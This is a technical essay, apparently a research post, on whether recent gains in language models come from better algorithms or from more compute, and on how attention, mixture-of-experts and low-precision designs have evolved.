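When a new small model outperforms an old large one, the two differ in both methods and scale, so the result shows that methods improved but not that scale stopped helping. Meta released 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 together, and the larger one did better. Hooker's examples are therefore good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence that a developer using today's methods would gain little from more compute.

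More recent progress supports her case. According to the post for Epoch AI, models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, most likely because of better data. Some of that data came from larger models or from practice environments that take a lot of compute to run. Companies also spend compute on experiments before they train the final model. The usual figures for training compute exclude most of this, so scale may have contributed more than they indicate.

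## Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that in a given year, better methods make parameters and tokens more useful by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. If the factor grows with compute, part of the progress they credited to better methods came from using more compute.

### Shifting a curve and changing its slope

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor. On a chart with logarithmic axes, it falls along a roughly straight line as compute grows. A better method can lower the whole line, which reduces this loss by the same proportion at every scale, or make the line steeper, so that the reduction grows with compute and matters much more for large runs.

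Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) and the new one a reducible loss of bC^(−β), where C is training compute. To match an old run that used compute C, the new method needs some other amount C′, for which

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For α/β = 0.8, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so it grows by a factor of about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute and about 16 for a millionfold increase. A method that halved the compute needed in a small experiment would therefore cut it by a factor of about 32 in a run a million times larger. If the new method has the smaller exponent, its advantage shrinks with compute and eventually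 becomes a disadvantage.

Exponents as close as 0.08 and 0.10 have a ratio of 0.8, so researchers have to measure slopes very accurately to tell a constant gain from a growing one.

### Small improvements that don't multiply

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold saving from its parts. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time to see how much each one contributes. Their baseline was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and they measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

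| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW, the standard optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

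These gains are small, and they also overlap. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains would have made it 3.55 times as efficient. The modern Transformer's combined gain over an LSTM was 7.9, compared with 21.7 for the product of the separate gains.

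They explain this by analogy with a car. A Ford Model T engine might work much worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so testing each old part in a modern car would overestimate how much each new part had improved. But the size of the shortfall depends on the method. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

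They could not easily test some other improvements at this size, so they took estimates from earlier work: about 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### The growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers

The researchers then looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained a series of Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and a series of LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They used the same text and tokenizer for both and tuned the learning rate for each series. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they fitted an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs.

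The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The researchers extrapolate a gap of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. With the fitted exponents, the gap grows by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's.

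The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the changes made since 2017 hardly affected the slope. If the difference is real, the algorithmic gain would grow by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

The other gain that depends on scale comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance of parameters and data. The MIT researchers calculated this gain from the Chinchilla law, not from experiments. By their formula, a developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice would have needed almost no extra compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed the advice.

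For 2023, the reconstruction has three parts:

- a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan and colleagues' advice;
- a gain of 3.7 from balancing parameters and data better;
- a gain of 2.6 from everything else they included, mostly mixture of experts.

These multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

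Nearly all of this total is extrapolation. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their share is more reliable than the total.

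Some commentary uses older figures. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the ICML 2026 website gives a total gain of 6,930×, with "close to 90%" from scale-dependent changes. The newer version of the paper gives half that total and nearly the same share.

The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable number in the study. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the MIT team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and says that better settings could narrow the gap between the two. On the other hand, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which may have favored the LSTMs, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs are weakest on tokens late in a passage.

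If the extrapolation is roughly right, an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match a well-balanced early Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the estimated compute of GPT-4. Recurrent networks might still have worked, as Branwen thought, but the extra compute they needed would have grown with every increase in scale. This is good evidence that scaling one architecture can come to require far too much compute, as the weak hypothesis predicts.

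The study is less favorable to the idea that small changes are enough. It concludes that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, because the many small refinements it measured added little. But it bases this conclusion on a single change of architecture, and it includes no experiments on data, mixture of experts or post-training.

### Whether better methods change the exponent

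Other researchers have found that exponents differ little across architectures or optimizers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites two such studies, by Joel Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2022). Several theories also suggest that the exponent depends mainly on the structure of the data. If these theories are right, a better architecture lowers the curve by a fixed amount, and the growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers must have another cause, such as poor tuning of the larger LSTMs.

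The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Hestness, Bansal and their colleagues mainly studied how error falls as training data grows, while the MIT researchers studied how it falls as compute grows. Two architectures could benefit equally from more data while one makes better use of extra parameters. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol gave the MIT study some support in 2021, when they found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modeling sound. But most changes in the MIT study, including the switch from SGD to AdamW, barely affected the slope. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether large changes of architecture are an exception.

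Researchers also disagree about optimizers, the part of the training algorithm that sets how much each parameter changes at each step. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that seven optimizers learned at different speeds, but when each used its best learning rate, the loss fell as D^(−1/3) for all seven, where D is the amount of data. By this account, the choice of optimizer affects how much a model learns per step but not how much it can learn from each example.

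Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found the opposite for model size. In a simplified mathematical model of learning, the scaling exponent was 0.31 with an advanced optimizer and 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent. They leave open whether this result applies to large language models, and cite evidence that the advantage may fade as models grow.

Researchers can't measure these exponents well. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters in more than 250 runs and fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each of five optimizers. The fitted data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.24 for Scion. But different exponents, paired with different coefficients, can give nearly the same curve over the range tested. Removing a single run could shift both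 numbers considerably.

Volkova and colleagues therefore give all optimizers the same exponents and let each optimizer multiply the effective number of parameters and tokens by its own factors. This formula predicts the loss of larger models better, but it assumes that the exponents are the same, so it doesn't show that they are.

The MIT researchers avoided some of this instability by fixing the floor and fitting loss against compute alone. Their exponents changed little when they tried other plausible floors. The difference between 0.067 and 0.093 is also large. I trust that difference as a description of their small models, but much less as a prediction for models trained with 65,000 times as much compute.

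### Gains that shrink as models grow

Some improvements work best in small models. AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Their developers have claimed that they train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims by comparing ten alternatives with a carefully tuned AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had used a poor baseline. In one widely copied setup, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. The best alternatives trained models with 100 million parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion only about 1.1 times as fast. The researchers fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted from it that Muon would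 do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

For a model of fixed size, however, the gain from the matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of training data. Developers increase both parameters and data as they scale up, so an optimizer's advantage can grow or shrink depending on how they divide compute between the two.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They adjusted two training settings, learning rate and weight decay, to suit each model's size. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, then kept a gain of about 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they used the same settings for every size, the gain quickly disappeared.

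They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly mistuning a large model can make a constant gain appear to shrink. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and describe fully checking the prediction only for AdamW. The decline they found may therefore be partly due to tuning. Neither study tested models anywhere near the size of today's largest.

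The evidence on data filtering covers a wider range of compute. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web, keeping what looks well written or informative. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and applied five filters to it. The loosest kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until more training stopped helping or they reached the limit of their budget.

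The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text never caught up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Large models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together after shuffling.

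The saving from a filter can therefore turn into a loss at large scale. But the researchers gave every model the same limited sample, and the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a model had to read repeatedly. The result applies mainly when good text runs out, and a developer with plenty of it would still save compute by filtering.

Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would begin to outperform training on data selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is some 2,000 times their estimate of the largest pretraining runs, and they expect filtering to remain useful below that scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a more gradual shift away from strict filtering as compute grows. Keeping only the top 3% of documents worked best in small runs,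 but the fitted trend suggests keeping the top 10 to 30% at 10²³ FLOP, depending on the collection.

### Why the credit has no unique division

When a gain depends on scale, the shares of progress credited to scale and to better methods depend on which is counted first. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a small run and by a factor of 1,000 in a run with a million times as much compute. The MIT researchers' constants imply roughly this growth in savings for early Transformers. A developer who adopts the new method and moves from the small run to the large one gets a result that would have taken the old method a billion times the original compute.

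If the developer changes the method first, the new method contributes a factor of 10 and the larger budget a factor of 100 million. Scale then accounts for eight of the nine orders of magnitude, or 89%. If the budget grows first, scale contributes a factor of a million and the new method a factor of 1,000, so scale accounts for six of the nine, or 67%. Nothing about the two models makes one order more correct. The Shapley method that Ho and colleagues used would average the two shares and give 78%, but averaging them is a convention for dividing the credit.

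The choice of baseline creates a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Compared with an LSTM, the model's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. There is no improvement relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which the study assumes a constant twofold gain. A high rate of progress measured against an old method therefore doesn't show that developers are still finding better methods.

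This makes it harder to defend the claim that scale is the main driver of progress, if that means scale accounts for the largest share of it. It fits better with the claim that progress depends on scale, since the Transformer would have saved much less compute without larger compute budgets.

### Progress with compute held fixed

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson (2025), a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, separates algorithmic improvements that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. He and his colleagues combined three of the first kind in a model with 165 million parameters and measured a gain of about 3.5 times. He considers the Transformer to be of the second kind and cites gains of 10 to 50 times for it at large scale. He concludes that researchers need a lot of compute to find and test the most valuable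 methods.

The MIT results support only part of this. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, but it was already about eightfold in very small models, so researchers could have noticed it without a large budget. Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a gain that grows with scale.

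*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, estimates how fast methods would have improved if compute had stayed the same. It uses projections from the MIT study, apparently an older version, since Forethought puts the LSTM's disadvantage in 2017 at 91 instead of 77. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

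Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which developers can do only once. In the newer version of the MIT study, the gains that don't depend on scale amount to a factor of 2.6 between 2017 and 2023, or a doubling about every four years. That figure leaves out better data, tokenizers and post-training, so the true rate was probably faster. Forethought thinks it rather likely that important post-training methods also work better at larger scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

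These figures matter for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more compute. If progress at fixed compute was slow in the past, the simplest forecast is that it will stay slow. But Forethought points out that the same evidence makes the past a worse guide. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, researchers working with 10³² FLOP might find many that would have been useless at 10²⁷. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, so the evidence could reasonably move a forecast in either direction.

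One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its supporters also want to restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If most of that fall depends on growing compute, the limit alone would hold back progress for longer, and restricting research would be less necessary.

The opposite policy, letting compute grow while slowing the search for better algorithms, would be harder to carry out. As the gain from a method grows, even a poor version becomes obviously better than what developers already use. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A badly built Transformer might then improve on an LSTM a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and its developer would still notice the improvement.

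## Changes to the Transformer for long inputs and larger models

The Transformer scales better than the LSTM, but attention requires much more computation as the input grows, and in the original design every added parameter increases the computation for each token. Developers have eased both problems by changing one part of the architecture at a time, as the weak scaling hypothesis predicts.

### What attention costs

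Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the token's embedding: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, then averages their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, write the output for token t as

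o_t = Σ α_i·v_i, with α_i = exp(q_t·k_i/√d) / Σ exp(q_t·k_j/√d)

where

- q_t is the query of token t, and k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i;
- both sums run over all tokens up to and including t;
- d is the length of each list, often 128;
- α_i is the weight of token i, and all the weights add up to 1.

Because of the exponential in softmax, one good match can get nearly all the attention weight, so a head can pick a single token out of many thousands.

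An input of N tokens contains about N²/2 pairs of tokens. Each pair takes roughly 4d operations per head, half for the comparison and half for the average. A layer with H heads therefore needs about 2HdN² operations for attention, and doubling the input quadruples that number. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and a model of the same shape would need about 260,000 times as much compute for attention over a million tokens.

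For short inputs, attention is a small part of a Transformer's total computation. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads that use vectors of 128 numbers. Calculations with the parameters take about 140 billion operations per token, and attention adds about 2.6 million for every earlier token. Attention therefore takes as many operations as the rest of the model after about 53,000 tokens, and almost 20 times as many at a million tokens.

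Long inputs also require a lot of memory. While a model writes an answer, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. At 2 bytes per number, the example model stores 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token. A single user's input of 131,072 tokens takes up 344 GB, more than four chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold. Scaling up the model increases the memory needed, because more layers and heads produce more keys and values.

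Developers reduce the computation needed for training by using mostly short texts. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax first trained its M2 model on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, then extended them to 32,000 and finally to 192,000. This doesn't reduce the computation needed to process long inputs when people use the model.

### Storing less for each token

Attention heads can share keys and values. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a 2019 design in which all heads share one set made long inputs practical but lowered performance, and that later designs recovered most of the loss. Grouped-query attention, now very common, gives each group of heads its own set. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains that latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, stores one short list of numbers per token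 in each layer. The model can compute the keys and values of all its heads from that list.

The table applies these designs to the example model. For latent attention, it assumes 576 numbers per layer, a value inferred from the memory figure for Kimi K3 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Memory per token | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
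| Separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 16,384 | 2.6 MB | 344 GB |
| Grouped-query attention with 8 sets | 2,048 | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 92 KB | 12 GB |
| One set for all heads | 256 | 41 KB | 5.4 GB |

Sharing saves memory but does little to reduce arithmetic. Each of the 64 heads still compares its own query with every earlier token, so the compute needed to process a long document grows with the square of its length.

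### Attending to part of the input

The simplest way to reduce the arithmetic is to use a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the last few hundred or thousand tokens. Sparse attention instead searches the whole input for the most relevant parts.

Lai and colleagues divide the input into blocks of 128 tokens and add a small index to each layer. For each new token, the index gives every earlier token a score that takes little compute, and each block gets the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group of heads then attends only to its 16 best blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the block that contains the new token. Because each block is either chosen or not, the usual training procedure can't adjust the index through that choice, so the researchers train it separately to imitate the weights of the main heads.

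They compared this design with full attention by training two models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. The loss curves were nearly identical. The sparse model scored 67.2% on MMLU, and the full-attention model scored 67.0%. On a test of finding information in inputs of 32,000 tokens, the sparse model scored 77.5 and the full-attention model 75.0. At a million tokens, sparse attention needed 28.4 times less compute than full attention. The measured speedups were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading the input and 7.6 times for writing, because the index takes time to run and the chips have to fetch scattered blocks from memory.

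Lai and colleagues switched a third model to sparse attention late in training and tested it on inputs of 128,000 tokens. It came within a point of full attention on the two overall scores but scored about two points lower at ranking and using retrieved documents. They list the remaining gap in retrieval as future work. The longest inputs in these quality tests were an eighth as long as those for which they report the speedups.

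The computation for sparse attention still grows quadratically with input length. For N tokens, the paper's formula gives 16,384N² operations per layer for full attention and 512N² + 67 million × N for the sparse version, assuming that the index uses lists of 128 numbers. This assumption reproduces the reported 28.4-fold reduction at a million tokens, where the index accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining operations. The reduction can't exceed a factor of 32 at any input length. The model also has to keep all keys and values, since a later token may need any block.

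DeepSeek saves memory and compute by merging tokens before storing them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two alternating kinds of layer. One merges small groups of tokens into single entries and then selects the most relevant ones. The other merges much larger groups and attends to all the resulting entries. In V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). These 20 layers reduce a million tokens to about 8,000 entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, because nearby words usually matter most.

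DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for keys and values. V3.2 already used sparse attention. V4 needs about 2% of the memory that grouped-query attention with 8 sets of keys and values would need. Storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 accounts for roughly a factor of two of that saving. DeepSeek also changed the optimizer and other parts of the architecture, so V4's better test scores don't show whether merging tokens did any harm.

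As attention gets faster, the rest of the model takes up a larger share of the running time. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) reports on adding sparse attention to two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models without retraining them. With inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, the full-attention layers processed the input about four times as fast, but the whole model was only 2.3 to 3 times as fast because its other layers had not changed. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, became worse at finding one item among many similar ones.

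### A memory of fixed size

Those other layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which needs no growing store of keys and values. If a head weights each value by the plain product of key and query, without the exponential, its output is Σ v_i(k_i·q_t). This equals (Σ v_i k_iᵀ)q_t, and the sum in brackets no longer depends on the query. The model can therefore keep the sum as a single matrix S and update it with each token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update for one common version as

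S_t = γS_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

where γ is a number below 1 that makes older tokens fade. With lists of 128 numbers, S has 128 × 128 entries whether the input contains a thousand tokens or a million, and each new token takes the same amount of work. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention is a kind of recurrent network, the family that the Transformer had replaced.

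Its main weakness, like that of the rest of the family, is recall. A matrix with 128 columns can hold at most 128 unrelated keys before they interfere, so a head can't reliably look up every detail of a long document. Newer versions use the space better. Gated DeltaNet looks up what the matrix already returns for a key and writes only the difference from the new value, so it corrects the old entry instead of adding another on top. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention also gives each dimension of the key its own rate of fading, so a head can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly.

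Developers usually combine the two kinds of attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes hybrids in which some layers keep full attention for looking up details, while the others use linear attention to reduce computation. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports on 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained with six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full-attention layers. The ratio hardly affected general text prediction, but recall improved a lot with more full-attention layers. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer.

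The largest hybrids follow this advice. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention, so its 397-billion-parameter version uses full attention in 15 of 60 layers, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of latent attention, according to the model card *Kimi K3*. K3 stores about 28 KB per token, or 29 GB for a million tokens, while the example model with separate keys and values would need 2.7 TB for the same million tokens.

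In its launch announcement, Kimi claims that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That figure includes better data, new training methods and several other changes to the architecture, so it doesn't measure the effect of linear attention alone. Kimi also mentions that linear attention makes caching harder. Companies save money by storing a model's keys and values for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. With full attention they can reuse these up to any token, but the matrix in linear attention holds only the state at the moment they saved it. Kimi's engineers had to write new software to handle this.

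### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax adopted a hybrid early, in MiniMax-Text-01, but in 2025 it built M2 with full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts. The team developed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again, but they didn't know whether that would hold in a still larger model, or what other weaknesses they had missed.

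Finding out would have taken a lot of compute, because reliably measuring a difference between two designs takes far more of it on harder tasks. Sun also thought the software for linear attention was immature. It made poor use of chips, was more sensitive to rounding, and lacked good support for reusing stored text. He considered these problems solvable.

The team also tried replacing some of M2's full attention with sliding windows, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the results. The last three rows are scores on programming and customer-service tasks after further training.

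| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer who ran only the first two tests would have adopted sliding windows. But the comparison disadvantages sliding windows more than it appears to, because MiniMax converted a model that had started with full attention. Sun says that the heads that retrieve earlier details form early in training and hardly adapt afterwards. A model that has sliding windows from the start might learn to compensate for their limited range.

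Windows can also be enough when the task doesn't depend on distant details. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) tested a model that reasons at length about mathematics problems. With a window of 8,192 tokens, the model scored 35.8% on a 2025 contest, compared with 34.2% for full attention. At a length of 128,000 tokens, it wrote about six times as fast as with full attention. Its reasoning averaged 19,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the window.

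MiniMax soon replaced full attention, and by June 2026 it had released M3 with the sparse attention that Lai and colleagues tested. Its experience shows both that targeted changes can work and why they take time. The hybrid's weakness appeared only after MiniMax had scaled it up, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already visible in small models.

### More parameters without more compute per token

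After attention, each layer passes every token through a feed-forward network, and these networks together hold most of the model's parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters, so doubling them roughly doubles the computation needed to train on each token and to generate each token of an answer.

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with a router and many smaller networks, called experts. The router calculates a score for each expert from the token's embedding, sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. M2 has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. It has 229.9 billion parameters, but each token uses only 9.8 billion.

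In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, N is the number of parameters that each token uses. MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would have needed 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Routers can send most tokens to a few experts, so the other experts learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. MiniMax and DeepSeek correct this by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 use a fixed rule instead of a learned router, assigning experts based on which token it is. This crude rule works, which suggests that part of the benefit of using experts comes simply from having more parameters.

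The size of the experts also matters. MiniMax compared two models that each had 17.8 billion parameters and used 2 billion per token. The first used 2 of 32 experts for each token, which allows 496 combinations. The second used 8 of 128 smaller experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion. The second model scored higher on a mathematics test (24.1% vs. 19.6%) and a programming test (32.5% vs. 29.7%), but only 0.4 points higher on MMLU.

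A mixture of experts performs worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the ratio of 229.9 to 9.8 overstates the gain. Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a gain of 2 at every scale, and Byrnes suggests 3 for the refined version in DeepSeek-V3. Forethought cites higher estimates of 7 at 10²² FLOP, from *Towards Greater Leverage*, and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*.

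Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, so a figure from small models could be too low for large ones. But this doesn't explain why the higher estimate comes from the smaller budget. The gap more likely comes from differences in the experts, in how well the researchers tuned the dense models, and in the fitted curves, where a small change in an exponent changes the estimate a lot. If a gain of 7 multiplies with the other gains, the total algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2023 rises from about 3,360 to nearly 12,000, much closer to the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

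The main drawback of a mixture-of-experts model is its memory use, because a developer has to store every expert even if most tokens use only a few. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. At half a byte each, the parameters take about 1.4 TB, and Kimi recommends running the model on at least 64 chips. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need only 52 GB and would fit on one chip. Tokens also have to travel between the chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek's engineers made typical use 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast by having chips calculate while they wait for data.

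### Fewer bits per number

Developers long used 16 bits for most numbers in their models. Using 8 bits halves the memory and lets suitable chips do about twice as many operations per second, but 4 bits allow only 16 different values. DeepSeek and Kimi switch to 4 bits for some of their models' parameters only after pretraining. They then continue training with the rounded values so that the models learn to work with them.

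The savings from using fewer bits are limited. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. Byrnes points out that one bit is the minimum. Moving from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory use by a factor of four, and further reductions can cut it by at most another factor of four.

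Some parts of a model also need more precision than others. DeepSeek keeps the numbers that encode a token's position at 16 bits. Sun reports that linear attention is far more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and that MiniMax had serious precision problems with it during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't always combine lower precision with other efficiency methods.

### What remains of the 2017 design

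Raschka's gallery lists models whose parameters anyone can download. Of the 23 entries dated October or November 2026, 18 use a mixture of experts, and only two have ordinary full attention in every layer. Ten combine full attention with sliding windows, the approach that failed for M2. Six use sparse or compressed attention, and five, including a new version of K3, have recurrent layers such as linear attention. All 23 still have some layers in which tokens attend directly to earlier tokens.

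Transformers still follow the basic design from 2017, alternating between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately. In the original Transformer, each layer also added its output to its input, so information could pass through a deep network unchanged. DeepSeek-V4 replaces this single path with several parallel ones and mixes them between layers. Earlier versions of this idea often became unstable in deep networks, so DeepSeek keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal by allowing only matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1.

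GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. This adds compute without adding parameters, the reverse of a mixture of experts.

Most of these changes reduce the compute models need without giving them new abilities. Sun doubts that anyone with infinite compute would bother with linear or sparse attention, and calls the search for them "a race to save compute". In MiniMax's direct comparisons, the designs that use less compute did about as well as full attention at best, and some were worse at recall or reasoning. A supporter of the strong hypothesis could say that more compute would have achieved the same results.

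At a million tokens, grouped-query attention needs about 50 times as much memory as DeepSeek-V4, and a company has to pay for that memory again for each user, which would have been hard to afford. A model that can read an entire code repository is of little use to a programmer who can't afford to run it, so the saving makes this ability available in practice. Input length was therefore a bottleneck, and modest changes to attention have eased it.

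Mixture of experts is a weaker example because developers could have reached the same loss with dense models a little later. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the delay would be half a year for a twofold compute gain and about two years for a twentyfold gain. The delay would get longer if the gain keeps growing with compute.

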